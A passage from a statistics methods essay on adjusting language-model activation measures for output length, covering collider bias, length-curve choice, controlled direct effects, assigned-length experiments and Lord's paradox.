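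When questions are repeated, differences in their difficulty can also steepen the slope, even if longer answers to the same question are no more uncertain than shorter ones. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes Mundlak's result that a single pooled slope is a weighted average of the slope within groups and the slope between them. Here the groups are questions, and adding each question's mean length to the regression as a second covariate separates the two slopes. The coefficient on a response's own length then comes only from comparing responses to the same question. A random intercept alone does not achieve this.

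When each condition has one response per question, a simpler analysis serves the same purpose. Researchers regress the difference in score on the difference in length across questions, and the intercept is the predicted difference in score when the lengths are equal. In the worked example, though, the average length difference is 3. If the two lengths for a question are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is about 1.4, so very few questions would have responses of equal length and the intercept would be mostly an extrapolation.

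Sampling each question several times under the same prompt gives a slope that isn't confounded by question difficulty, but the estimate may be imprecise. In Merzouk and colleagues' study, repeated answers to the same question typically differed by 30 to 35 tokens. Using a slope estimated over that range to adjust for a 300-token gap would multiply a small error many times.

### Choosing the shape of the length curve

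Linear regression adjustment removes only the linear part of a relationship. Yu and colleagues list the belief that it removes the whole relationship as a common error.

Assuming the wrong relationship between length and the activation measure can create a difference where none exists. Suppose activations follow the same random walk under two prompts, so that directness (displacement divided by the distance travelled) is 1/√*n* in both, where *n* is the response length in tokens. One prompt produces responses of around 200 tokens and the other around 500, with the same narrow spread. Directness averages about 0.071 and 0.045, a raw gap of −0.026. A common-slope model with length in tokens predicts a gap of −0.033, so the longer responses appear straighter than expected by 0.007. Using the logarithm of length reduces this false difference only to 0.005, while using 1/√*n* eliminates it because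 that is the true curve.

Many studies assume a shape for the relationship between a measure and length without discussing it. Dividing a measure by the number of tokens assumes that it grows in proportion to length, starting from zero. In the worked example, dividing each condition's mean score by its mean length gives 0.70 for A and 0.48 for B, which reverses the raw gap. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) compares reasoning sentences that an editor kept with those the editor removed, and finds that the kept sentences moved the hidden state further per token. But under a random walk, displacement grows only as √*n*, so a sentence four times as long has half the displacement per token. If the removed sentences were longer, some of the difference could come from dividing by length.

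*SPARK* (2026) regresses the logarithm of a hidden-state measure on the logarithm of token length, separately in each subject area, and keeps the residual. This log-log form allows the measure to grow as any power of length, and the regression estimates that power from the data.

Polynomials and splines (smooth curves made of joined pieces) are more flexible, and Yu and colleagues recommend them for relationships that may not be straight. But fitting these curves requires responses from both conditions at similar lengths. In the worked example, the midpoint between the two mean lengths is 350 tokens, and only about 13 of the 200 responses fall on the other condition's side of it. A very flexible curve could rise steeply near 350 tokens and absorb a real difference between the conditions.

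Sorting responses into length bins avoids choosing a curve, but responses within a bin still differ in length. Yu and colleagues warn that coarse categories don't remove all of the covariate's influence. Dahlem and colleagues' procedure for hallucination detectors deals with this by also regressing on length within each bin.

### Trajectories of reasoning models

Gjølbye and colleagues found that harder programming problems went with less direct paths before adjustment and more direct paths after it, which shows how much can depend on these choices. Their regression had problem difficulty in place of a prompt condition. They used 500 problems in each of three areas: competitive programming from the Codeforces website, mathematics, and Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula.

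To measure difficulty, they ran 32 models on the problems and fitted a Rasch model, a tool from educational testing in which the chance of success depends on the solver's ability minus the problem's difficulty. The resulting difficulties correlated with Codeforces' own ratings at 0.55. They then compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned models from the same families, such as QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Each model attempted each problem five times, and the researchers recorded its activations at five layers, every ten tokens, until the final answer began.

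For each model and layer, they averaged directness over the five attempts, regressed it on log length across problems, and computed the rank correlation between the residuals and difficulty. They then took the median over layers. After this adjustment, reasoning training was associated with a clearly different pattern only in programming. On Codeforces, the correlation changed from negative to positive in all six reasoning models (median −0.73 to +0.41), while the adjusted median for the baselines was −0.04. The adjusted medians for reasoning models and baselines were much closer in mathematics (+0.05 and −0.11) and nearly equal in satisfiability (+0.26 and +0.24).

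The researchers used a two-step analysis that removed length from directness but not from difficulty. For ordinary correlations, leaving length in difficulty multiplies the correlation by √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is now the correlation between difficulty and log length. If *r* were 0.7, a reported correlation of 0.41 would be about 0.57 with length removed from both. Rank correlations follow this rule only approximately, but leaving length in difficulty is unlikely to have produced the reversal, because shrinking a correlation does not change its sign. It does make models harder to compare, because *r* can differ between them.

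Several checks support the programming result. It held at all five layers. The reasoning models' median was +0.40 among correct solutions, though it fell to +0.10 among incorrect ones. The correlation was also present in the first tenth of each solution, but this does not rule out an arithmetic effect of length, because a tenth of a long solution still contains more steps than a tenth of a short one.

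The cause remains unknown. In one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the researchers erased the directions that a linear probe could use to predict difficulty, and the programming correlation fell only from 0.4829 to 0.4828. Pushing activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing them along a random one. In the four models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the correlation was associated with how often the text changed strategy or expressed doubt. But the labels and the paths come from the same text, so we cannot tell from this association which produced the other.

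### How far the result depends on the curve

Gjølbye and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other length corrections. They also applied all four corrections to a second measure, curvature variability, which is the standard deviation of how sharply the path bends from point to point. The table shows how closely each alternative agreed with the main correction across models. A value of +1 means the models' adjusted correlations fall in the same order under both corrections, and −1 means the order is reversed.

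| Alternative to the main correction | Directness | Curvature variability |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on 1/√length | +0.96 | +0.96 |
| Log of the measure on log length | −0.003 | +0.95 |
| Length bins | −0.62 | +0.50 |

The +0.96 for directness is weaker support than it looks, because the two corrections are nearly the same. Log length and 1/√length have a correlation of −0.98 for lengths spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1,000 and 30,000 tokens. The result does count against the explanation that the paths were random walks and the reversal came from fitting a logarithm to a 1/√*n* curve, because the second correction should then have removed the reversal.

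The log-log correction changes both the scale of directness and the shape of the curve. A residual of 0.01 is a tenth of a directness of 0.10 but a third of a directness of 0.03, so deviations of the same size count for more in long, indirect solutions. An agreement of −0.003 means that a model's rank under the main correction does not predict its rank under this one. With bins, the models that ranked highest under the main correction tended to rank lowest. Differences in length within each bin could explain this reversal, since harder problems would still tend to have longer and therefore less direct solutions. A poor fit of the logarithmic curve could also explain it, and the agreement figures do not separate the two explanations. The figures are also imprecise because the study had only eleven distinct models.

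The researchers checked for leftover length dependence and found little rank correlation between the directness residuals and log length. However, a fitted curve that is too high in the middle and too low at both ends can pass this test, because the errors cancel. Plotting the residuals against length would be a better check.

Curvature variability ranks the models more consistently, and Gjølbye and colleagues recommend reading it alongside directness. However, the size of its correlation with difficulty depends on the correction. On Codeforces, the reasoning models' median correlation ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 across the four corrections, and the baselines' median under the main correction was also −0.02. Curvature variability's residuals also remained moderately associated with length.

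The researchers report that the programming gap in directness between reasoning models and baselines remained after all four corrections, though its size varied. This supports the claim that the two groups' paths respond differently to difficulty in programming. However, +0.41 shouldn't be treated as the strength of the relationship or used to rank individual models, because both the value and the ranking depend on which curve the researchers subtracted.

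## When the prompt itself changes the length

Even with the right curve for length, an adjusted difference can mislead, because the prompt affects the length. Textbook examples of regression adjustment use covariates that the treatment can't change, such as a patient's age in a drug trial. Output length is what statisticians call a post-treatment variable, because the treatment, here the prompt, can change it. Adjusting for such a variable can hide a real effect or make one appear where none exists.

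### The causal diagram

A causal diagram has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. For the usual prompt comparison, the arrows are:

- prompt → output length
- prompt → activations
- output length → activations
- question difficulty → output length
- question difficulty → activations

Question difficulty here represents any unrecorded cause of both length and activations. The experimenter chooses the prompt, so no arrow points to it, and the unadjusted difference in activations between conditions estimates the prompt's total effect.

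Three paths connect the prompt to the activations. The prompt affects the activations directly, and it also affects them through length, which makes length a mediator. The third path runs from the prompt to length, backwards along the arrow from difficulty to length, and then from difficulty to the activations. The prompt has no effect along this path, since it can't change how hard a question is. Length blocks the path because it is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point into.

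That changes once an analysis conditions on length, whether by adding it as a covariate or by keeping only responses of a certain length. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables*, define collider bias as the spurious association that conditioning on a collider produces. Adjusting for length therefore blocks the path through the mediator but also opens a path through difficulty. Random assignment does not prevent this. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) points out that the association appears in randomised trials even when the treatment affects nobody's outcome.

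### How adjustment can create a difference

Suppose that

length = condition + difficulty + noise

activation measure = difficulty

Condition is 0 for "be brief" and 1 for "reflect carefully". Difficulty and noise are independent and have the same distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Length is in arbitrary units. Neither the prompt nor the length affects the measure, so the true effect is 0, and the raw difference correctly averages 0.

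Within each condition, the covariance between the measure and length is 1 and the variance of length is 2, so the slope is 0.5. The mean lengths differ by 1, so the adjusted difference is 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5.

The estimate of −0.5 arises because, at equal length, the regression compares harder questions under the brief prompt with easier questions under the reflective one. For a response of length 1 in the brief condition, difficulty and noise must add up to 1, and each contributes half on average, so the expected difficulty is 0.5. For a response of the same length in the reflective condition, the prompt contributes 1, so difficulty and noise must add up to 0 and the expected difficulty is 0. More data would make the estimate more precise without moving it towards zero.

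Asking the same questions under both prompts doesn't prevent this, because responses of equal length can still come from questions of different difficulty. The coefficient returns to 0 only if the regression also includes question difficulty or compares responses to the same question.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* gives an explanation, due to Frangakis and Rubin, that doesn't need a diagram. Every question has two potential response lengths, one under each prompt. A 300-token response under "reflect carefully" may come from a question that would get 100 tokens under "be brief", while a 300-token response under "be brief" may come from one that would get 700 tokens under "reflect carefully". Comparing these responses means comparing different questions. In general, the comparison has a causal interpretation only if the two potential lengths are equal, and they aren't when the prompt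 changes the length.

A survey experiment on 1,234 people shows how large the distortion can be. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) showed participants a short biography of a Colorado judge. A random half also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 on a four-point scale. When the analysis controlled for how far participants thought her politics were from their own, the estimated drop shrank to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. Among participants who thought her politics were close to their own, the endorsement seemed to raise support by 0.26.

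The endorsement had made the judge seem more conservative, so people who felt close to her after reading about it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading about it. The subgroup analysis therefore compared conservatives with centrists. Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 political science experiments published in three leading journals between 2012 and 2014 had conditioned on a post-treatment variable.

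Dropping observations can have the same effect as adding a covariate. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which election officials received emails from senders with apparently white or Latino names. The officials answered 70.5% of the emails from white names and 64.8% of those from Latino names, and the researchers then compared how friendly the replies were. But officials who reply to a Latino name may differ from those who reply to a white one. Prompt studies run the same risk when they discard responses that are too short, hit a token limit or fail a quality test.

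### When statisticians accept the adjustment

The review *Causal Inference* (2017) credits Cochran (1957) and Rosenbaum (1984) with showing that treating post-treatment variables like ordinary covariates generally biases causal estimates. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls adjusting for such variables "almost always a bad idea".

*The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable* (Rosenbaum, 1984) describes two situations in which observational researchers might adjust for a post-treatment variable. In the first, the variable stands in for an important earlier variable that nobody measured. In the second, the groups differ greatly on a variable that the treatment was not expected to change much. Neither situation fits a prompt experiment well, because the assignment of prompts already balances difficulty and researchers expect a reflection prompt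 to lengthen responses.

Researchers can also measure difficulty before the comparison, for instance by running every question under a neutral prompt and recording the response's length or accuracy. The condition can't affect these values, so they are safe covariates. In surveys, questions asked before the treatment can prime people to respond differently to it. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem. It doesn't arise for a language model run in a fresh context, because nothing carries over from the earlier run.

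When adjustment seems unavoidable, Rosenbaum recommends checking how the conclusion changes under a range of plausible assumptions. *Negative Control Outcome Adjustment in Early-Phase Randomized Trials* (2024), a paper on vaccine trials, uses a linear version of this approach, in which the bias is proportional to the treatment's effect on the adjusted variable. A prompt's effect on length is easy to measure, so the main unknown is how much of the slope on length comes from a hidden common cause.

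In the invented uncertainty probe example, the raw difference was 0.30, the length gap was 300 tokens and the slope was 0.08 per 100 tokens. The table gives the prompt's effect at fixed length for different assumptions about that slope.

| Share of the slope due to a hidden cause | Slope due to length itself, per 100 tokens | Prompt's effect at fixed length |
|---|---|---|
| −25% | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
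| 25% | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The share is negative if the hidden cause lengthens responses but lowers the score. Familiar topics might do this if they lead to long, confident answers. The usual adjusted difference of 0.06 is correct only in the second row. A researcher who can't rule out the other rows should report the range.

### When adjustment gives a controlled direct effect

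Adjusting for length removes the mediated part of the effect, and sometimes that is the purpose. The target is then the controlled direct effect, the prompt's effect with length held at *n* tokens. *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding* gives conditions under which regression can recover it. With questions as the background variable, the formula becomes

controlled direct effect at *n* = average over questions of (mean measure under "reflect" at length *n* − mean measure under "be brief" at length *n*)

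The formula requires that nothing unrecorded affects both the choice of prompt and the activations. Assigning the prompt meets this requirement, provided no filter later removes responses unevenly. The formula also assumes that one response's prompt and length do not affect another's activations, which is reasonable if each response comes from a separate run.

The hardest condition to meet is that length must be as good as random among responses to the same question under the same prompt. Comparing responses to the same question controls for its difficulty, but not for causes that vary from one sample to the next. For example, if a model begins with an approach that fails, it writes more because it has to start again, and the failure may also raise its uncertainty score. Length and the score would then be correlated even though the question and the prompt are the same.

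The prompt can also change a variable that affects both length and the score. For example, if "reflect carefully" makes the model consider more alternatives, considering them may lengthen the response and raise the score. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* calls such variables post-treatment or intermediate confounders. In an ordinary regression, omitting the number of alternatives biases the coefficient on length, but including it removes part of the prompt's direct effect.

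Finally, the formula assumes that activations are the same whether a response happens to be 300 tokens long or an intervention makes it that long. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) stresses that a controlled direct effect needs a well-defined intervention on the mediator, which here is length. A researcher could ask for 300 tokens, cut the response off there, or stop the model from ending sooner. Activations will probably differ between a finished answer and an interrupted one, so "the effect at 300 tokens" is incomplete unless the researcher says how the length was set.

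Even a correct controlled direct effect does not show how much of the total effect came through length. In the invented case, subtracting 0.06 from 0.30 does not show that length accounts for 80% of the effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) argues against defining an indirect effect as the total effect minus the controlled direct effect. If the prompt and length interact, the controlled direct effect changes with the length chosen, so the difference changes too. The difference can even be nonzero when the prompt has no effect on length.

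Researchers who want to split the total effect into direct and indirect parts need natural effects instead. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015* defines the natural direct effect as the change from switching the treatment while leaving the mediator at its untreated value. Here, each reflective response would be as long as the response to the same question would have been under "be brief". Natural effects require all the confounding assumptions above and others, including that there are no intermediate confounders.

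### Assigning length by experiment

If the experimenter sets a target length, difficulty can't influence it. The clearest test of this approach on a language model measured outputs rather than activations. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained Qwen3.8-27B to write Korean in a shorter style with fewer lists. On general prompts, the median response fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152. When discussing investments, the model also gave fewer financial warnings, such as that investors may lose their principal, although the training didn't address these warnings.

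Han searched the responses for required warnings with two pattern-matching detectors, one strict and one loose. The strict detector found 27.6% of the warnings in the original model's responses and 6.1% after style training. With the loose detector, the share fell from 36.4% to 14.0%. Both drops were about 22 percentage points.

To test whether shorter responses explained the loss, Han first regressed disclosure on the model version and the logarithm of length. The coefficient on model version changed sign, which implied that the style-trained model gave more warnings at equal length. Han discarded this result, arguing that length was a post-treatment variable and the regression had over-adjusted. The two models' typical lengths also differed so much that the regression probably had to extrapolate, which could have contributed to the reversal.

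Han then added an instruction to the system prompt asking for 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters, and ran both models on 192 prompts. Han set the token limit high enough that no response was cut off, since a cut could have removed a warning at the end. The table shows the style-trained model's disclosure rate minus the original model's, in percentage points.

| Assigned length | Loose detector | Strict detector |
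|---|---|---|
| None | −22.3 | −21.8 |
| 100 characters | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| 200 characters | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| 400 characters | −5.1 | −3.3 |
| 800 characters | −5.3 | −4.4 |

The differences were indistinguishable from zero at 100 and 200 characters. At 400 and 800 characters, a gap of 3 to 5 points remained, and the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero under both detectors.

Assigning a length does not remove every difference. A third version of the model, which Han had also trained to give the warnings, scored 60 to 82 points higher than the original at every target. At the 800-character target, its median response was 620 characters, against 1,062 for the original, so it was not giving more warnings by writing more.

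These medians also show that models don't follow length instructions exactly. Han nevertheless grouped responses by the length requested, which clinical researchers call intention-to-treat analysis. In a drug trial, this means comparing patients by the drug they were assigned, even if they never took it. Grouping by realised length would reintroduce the collider, because whatever made a response overshoot its target might also affect its warnings. The drawback is that the estimate describes the effect of training when both models are asked for 800 characters, and their actual lengths may still differ.

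Another part of the study shows how grouping by something the training has changed can mislead. On ambiguous questions about social groups, where the correct answer is "unknown", further safety training cut stereotyped answers from 1,397 to 535 out of 8,139. But among the questions on which each version did not abstain, the stereotyped share rose from 86% to 93%. The safety training had mostly made the model abstain, leaving a small set of questions that the earlier version had already answered with stereotypes. It added only 11 stereotyped answers to questions on which the earlier version had abstained.

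Han reasonably concludes only that shorter responses are enough to reproduce most of the loss of warnings, not that they caused it in the style-trained model. The near-zero gaps at the shortest targets are weaker evidence than they look, because the original model may rarely give warnings in 100 characters, which would leave style training few to remove. The 22-point gap came from 48 prompts and the others from the larger set, so the change in prompts may account for some of the drop. Han also could not confirm from the stored records which model version had produced the disclosure responses.

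### What else a length instruction changes

Changing length alone is difficult. In a separate experiment, Han shortened training examples by cutting them off at the end of a sentence. The share containing clarifying questions fell from 34% to 9%, and the share containing hedges fell from 52% to 24%, because the model's questions and qualifications tended to come near the end. Training on these shortened examples didn't shorten the model's responses, which still had a median length of about 1,300 characters.

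Asking for a specific length can also change the content of a response. A model asked for 100 tokens may leave out statements of uncertainty, while one asked for 800 may add examples and headings. Dunefsky and colleagues found that models represent a requested length internally, which further complicates comparisons of activations. An instruction to write 800 tokens may also conflict with "be brief" in the prompt, and that conflict could affect the activations.

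A sensible design uses the same length instructions in both conditions and pairs every prompt with every target. Any effect that an instruction has equally under both prompts then cancels out of the comparison, but effects that depend on the prompt, such as the conflict with "be brief", remain. It also helps to report the actual output lengths. If a 400-token target produces 450 tokens under "reflect carefully" and 250 under "be brief", the target has narrowed the length gap but not closed it.

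Assigned targets can also provide a better slope for the regression. Suppose that raising the target lengthens responses by 150 tokens on average and raises the uncertainty score by 0.06. The slope is then 0.04 per 100 tokens, half the 0.08 observed within conditions, and the adjusted difference for the invented probe becomes 0.18 instead of 0.06. Economists call this an instrumental variable estimate. Difficulty cannot bias it, but it assumes that the instruction affects the score only through realised length, which would be false if the instruction also changed how much the model hedges.

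### Response time in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have had the same argument about response time. Mumford and colleagues named it the response time paradox. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word is printed. They are slower when the word names a different colour, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows more activity in the medial frontal cortex. Psychologists treat the delay as evidence of a conflict between two possible answers, but in an analysis of brain activity it can look like a nuisance variable to remove.

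The reason to adjust is that activity in this region may increase with time spent on any task. In *BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter*, Yarkoni, Barch and colleagues (2009) examined five datasets from a range of tasks and found that activation came later on slow trials across widely distributed regions. *A thin line between conflict and reaction time effects* argues that response time confounds the usual comparison of high- and low-conflict trials, and that studies of conflict need to account for it.

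The argument against controlling for response time is that it may be the best available measure of conflict. Some mismatched words cause more trouble than others, and response time captures this variation, which the label "mismatched" misses. On this view, removing response time also removes the conflict. Kim, Carp and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Congruency Effects in the Multi-Source Interference Task Vanish in Healthy Youth*, explain that the conflict theory therefore predicts equal activity in trials of different types with the same response time. In their study of young people, the difference in activity between trial types vanished after they controlled for response time. But a theory based purely on time spent predicts the same result, so the finding could not distinguish between the two theories.

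Weissman and Carp (2013), in *The Congruency Effect in the Posterior Medial Frontal Cortex*, scanned 24 adults during a conflict task and a simpler task with only one possible response. Response time still varies in the simpler task, but there is no conflict between responses. Weissman and Carp concluded that the activity fitted time on task better than conflict. The question remains open because *Brain Activations Related to Saccadic Response Conflict*, a study of eye movements, reports conflict-related activity that was not sensitive to time on task.

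Researchers could run a similar test of the uncertainty probe by asking for longer answers to questions the model can answer easily, such as a list of 40 European cities instead of ten. If the score rises with length as steeply on these questions as it does under "reflect carefully", the slope probably has little to do with uncertainty, and subtracting it is easier to justify. If the score stays flat, the slope under the reflection prompt may come from real doubt, and subtracting it would remove what the probe was meant to measure.

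## Lord's paradox: two analyses, two answers

The best-known case in statisticians' debate over adjusted and unadjusted comparisons is Lord's paradox, which comes from a two-page note that the statistician Frederic Lord published in 1967. In the paradox, two reasonable analyses of the same data give different answers, though neither contains an arithmetical error.

### Students weighed twice

*Lord's Paradox Revisited* (Pearl, 2016) reprints most of Lord's note. In Lord's example, a university wants to know how the diet in its dining halls affects students' weight, and whether the effect differs between men and women. It weighs every student in September and again in June. Many students gain or lose weight, but the distribution of weights within each sex is the same in June as in September.

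The first statistician compares the average weight gains of men and women. Both are zero, so this statistician sees no sign that the diet affected men and women differently. The second statistician fits a common-slope model with June weight as the outcome and September weight as the covariate. In June, men are heavier on average than women who had the same September weight, so this statistician concludes that men gained more.

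Suppose women's weights average 0 and men's average 2 in both months, in arbitrary units. Within each sex, a student who starts one unit heavier ends 0.5 units heavier on average. The difference in average gains is 0 − 0 = 0, while the difference in final weight adjusted for starting weight is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.

Suppose a woman and a man both weigh 1 in September, which is above the average for women and below the average for men. The regression predicts that each will move halfway back towards the average for their sex, so she is expected to end at 0.5 and he at 1.5. At every starting weight, a man's expected gain is one unit higher than a woman's. But within each sex, the expected gain falls by half a unit for each extra unit of starting weight. Men start two units heavier on average, which offsets the one-unit difference, so the average gain is the same for both sexes.

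### The algebra

In general,

difference in gains = final difference − starting difference

adjusted difference = final difference − *b* × starting difference

where *b* is the slope within groups. Subtracting the first line from the second gives (1 − *b*) × starting difference. The two answers therefore agree only if the slope is 1 or the groups start equal. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, point out that comparing gains amounts to running the second statistician's regression with the slope forced to equal 1. Comparing June weights alone forces it to equal 0.

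| Analysis | Slope on September weight | Difference between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| June weights alone | 0 | 2.0 |
| June weights adjusted for September | 0.5 (estimated) | 1.0 |
| Gains | 1 | 0.0 |

If weights are equally spread out in both months, the slope equals the correlation between September and June weights, which is below 1 whenever individual weights fluctuate. So the paradox needs only two groups with different, stable averages and members whose weights fluctuate. *Lord's Paradox and two network meta-analysis models* (Tu and Hodges, 2025) simulates 200 students, with a slope of 0.77 and a starting gap of 14.7 kg between men and women. The men gained 0.37 kg less than the women on average, but 3.02 kg more after adjustment for starting weight.

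The conflict also occurs in real data. *Correcting for a Baseline Difference in Group Comparisons on a Binary Outcome* (Van Breukelen, 2026) reanalysed a trial in which Dutch schoolchildren received letters discouraging smoking. Fewer children smoked at the start in the letter group than in the control group, even though the researchers had assigned schools at random. Five months later, adjusting for initial smoking gave a significant difference between the groups, but comparing changes did not. Four months after that, only comparing changes did. Allowing for the grouping of children within schools weakened both contradictions, but not a similar one between the two later measurements.

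Researchers have not settled on one method. *Target parameters and bias in non-causal change-score analyses with measurement errors* cites a review of prominent psychology journals that found 77% of studies of change adjusted for the starting score.

### What Holland and Rubin, and Pearl, assume

Paul Holland and Donald Rubin argued in 1983 that both statisticians are right as long as they only describe the data. But estimating the diet's effect requires comparing each student's June weight with what that student would have weighed on another diet. Every student in Lord's example ate the university's food, so nobody observed that second weight, and the comparison depends on an assumption about it.

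In the invented example, which statistician is right depends on this assumption. If students on another diet would have kept their September weights, the university's diet had an average effect of 0 on both sexes, and the first statistician is right. Suppose instead that each student's June weight on the other diet would have been 0.5 × September weight + *c*, for some constant *c*. Women would then have averaged *c* and men 1 + *c*. They actually averaged 0 and 2, so the university's diet had an average effect of −*c* on women and 1 − *c* on men, and the second statistician's difference of 1.0 is right. No analysis of Lord's data can test either assumption.

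Pearl asks about the effect of sex instead of diet. Sex influences September weight, which influences June weight, so September weight is a mediator. The first statistician then estimates the total effect of sex on weight gain, and the second estimates the direct effect, with September weight held fixed. In a linear model,

total effect on gain = direct effect − (effect of sex on September weight) × (1 − *b*)

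which here is 1.0 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The second statistician's answer is a direct effect only if no unrecorded variable influences both September and June weight. If there is such a variable, adjustment causes collider bias. Holland and Rubin would not call sex a cause at all, because nobody can assign it, but this objection doesn't apply to prompts.

Pearl also discusses a version by Wainer and Brown in which heavier students tend to choose one of two dining halls that serve different diets. September weight now influences the choice of hall, which makes it a confounder. Pearl concludes that only the second statistician is right and that no assumption could justify the first. This goes too far because, as Van Breukelen notes, comparing gains works if both groups would have changed equally without the treatment. That could be true if students chose halls according to some lasting trait, such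 as build, and September weight was only a noisy indicator of it. If September weight itself influences the choice, as in Pearl's diagram, comparing gains works only with a slope of 1, which Lord's data rule out.

Holland and Rubin agree with Pearl that the scatterplot cannot show which analysis is correct. The same data, and therefore the same regression output, could come from students who differ by sex or from students who chose a hall by weight. Holland and Rubin require an assumption about outcomes under the other diet, and Pearl requires a causal diagram.

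Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023), in *Lord's 'paradox' explained*, reject the common view that the two statisticians simply answer different questions. They argue that researchers who ask about change usually want to know about the part of the final value that the starting value did not determine. In Lord's example this is the direct effect, and comparing gains generally gets it wrong. In their simulation, the true direct effect was 6.0 kg. Comparing gains gave 0.0 kg, while adjusting for exact starting weights gave 6.0 kg. With measurement error in the starting weights, the adjusted estimate rose to 7.8 kg, because the error flattened the slope for starting weight and the adjustment subtracted too little. Averaging two starting measurements reduced the estimate to 7.0 kg. When they added physical activity, which depended on sex and affected both weights, adjusting for exact starting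 weights gave only 2.4 kg.

These results are a good reason not to use gains to estimate a direct effect. But they don't show that a researcher must want the direct effect, and the total effect of sex on weight gain in the simulation is zero.

### Groups that differ by nature

Miller and Chapman (2001), in *Misunderstanding Analysis of Covariance*, object to the phrase "controlling for" itself. Their main example compares the basketball skill of third and fourth graders, adjusted for age. School grades are based largely on age, so removing age also removes most of what distinguishes the groups. The adjusted analysis compares unusually old third graders with unusually young fourth graders, and neither group represents its grade. Miller and Chapman also quote Cohen and Cohen's joke that the Himalayas and the Catskills have the same average height after adjustment for atmospheric pressure.

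They do approve of ANCOVA when groups differ on the covariate only by chance, and one of their examples resembles the output length problem. Suppose researchers show videos of various lengths to patients with two kinds of phobia and record each patient's peak anxiety. If the average length is the same in both groups, adjusting for length removes noise from the comparison. If one group saw longer videos on average, the adjustment also changes what the researchers are comparing.

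For prompts, the objection is stronger when length is part of what defines the condition. A 400-token response to "be brief" means the model largely failed to follow the instruction, so comparing it with a typical 400-token response to "reflect carefully" is much like comparing the old third graders with the young fourth graders. If one prompt specifies a formal tone and the other a friendly one, any difference in length is incidental, and comparing responses of equal length makes more sense.

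Miller and Chapman go further and say that no statistical method can show how two groups would compare if they did not differ on the covariate. That is too strong when researchers can set the covariate directly, as Han did by assigning response lengths. But it is a fair warning about regressions in which few response lengths occur in both conditions.

### Two activation readings in one response

An exact counterpart of Lord's example needs two readings from the same probe. The baseline could be the uncertainty score at the last token of the prompt, and the outcome could be the score 300 tokens into the response. Both scores have the same units, so subtracting one from the other makes sense.

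Suppose the groups are questions the model goes on to answer correctly and questions it gets wrong. The correct group averages 0 at both points, the incorrect group averages 2 at both, and the slope is 0.5. Average uncertainty has not risen in either group, so comparing gains shows no difference. But among responses with the same baseline score, those that turn out wrong score 1.0 higher at the later reading, so that reading helps predict errors even when the baseline is known. Neither result measures an effect of correctness, because the researchers took the second reading before the model had finished its answer.

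Noise in the baseline is a concern here too. A score from a single token may depend on the question's wording as well as on uncertainty, and the effect of wording would flatten the slope and inflate the adjusted difference. Averaging the score over several rewordings of the question might help, but running the same prompt again won't, because it gives essentially the same score.

Gilthorpe and Tu (2020), replying to Nickerson and Brown, use the order of events to decide whether a covariate is a confounder or a mediator. When comparing two models, as in Lord's comparison of the sexes, the baseline reading is a mediator because the choice of model comes first and affects both readings. The two models' scores must also be on a common scale. Different models represent information in different directions, so each usually needs its own probe, and a unit on one probe may not equal a unit on the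 other.

The baseline is also a mediator in a comparison of two prompts, because it is measured at the last prompt token, after the model has read the instruction. Suppose that "reflect carefully" immediately raises the score from 0 to 2 and the score stays there. The prompt's effect on the later reading is 2, but the difference in gains is 0, so a researcher who looked only at gains would conclude that the prompt did nothing. One of the conditions Tennant and colleagues list for using gains is that the exposure must not affect the outcome before the baseline measurement.

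Researchers can avoid the problem by putting the question before the instruction and taking the baseline at the end of the question. A token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it, so the baseline is identical under both prompts and all three analyses in the table above give the same answer.

### When the covariate is length

There is no meaningful gain score when the covariate is output length, because the result of subtracting length from a probe score depends on the unit of length. In the invented uncertainty probe example, the brief responses averaged 100 tokens and a score of 0.30, and the reflective ones averaged 400 tokens and a score of 0.60. With length in thousands of tokens, score minus length is 0.20 in both conditions, so the difference between conditions is zero. With length in tokens, the difference is −299.7.

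The analyst still has to choose between the raw and adjusted differences, which can have opposite signs. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, simulated 1,000 men whose birth weight, adult weight and blood pressure were all positively correlated. Men with a high birth weight had blood pressure 2.49 mmHg higher than the others, but 2.94 mmHg lower after adjustment for adult weight. The sign reverses when the slope times the covariate gap has the same sign as the raw difference and is larger in magnitude, as it was for Gjølbye and colleagues' reasoning trajectories.

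Nickerson and Brown object that this is not Lord's paradox, which compares gains with adjusted values, and that subtracting body weight from blood pressure makes no sense. They have a good case on the terminology, at least for Lord's 1967 example. But Gilthorpe and Tu answer that Lord published a note in 1969 about covariates and outcomes on different scales, where the choice is whether to adjust. His example compared the college grades of two groups of students who had entered with different aptitude scores. Output length and activations fit this example better than the 1967 one, which used students' weights.

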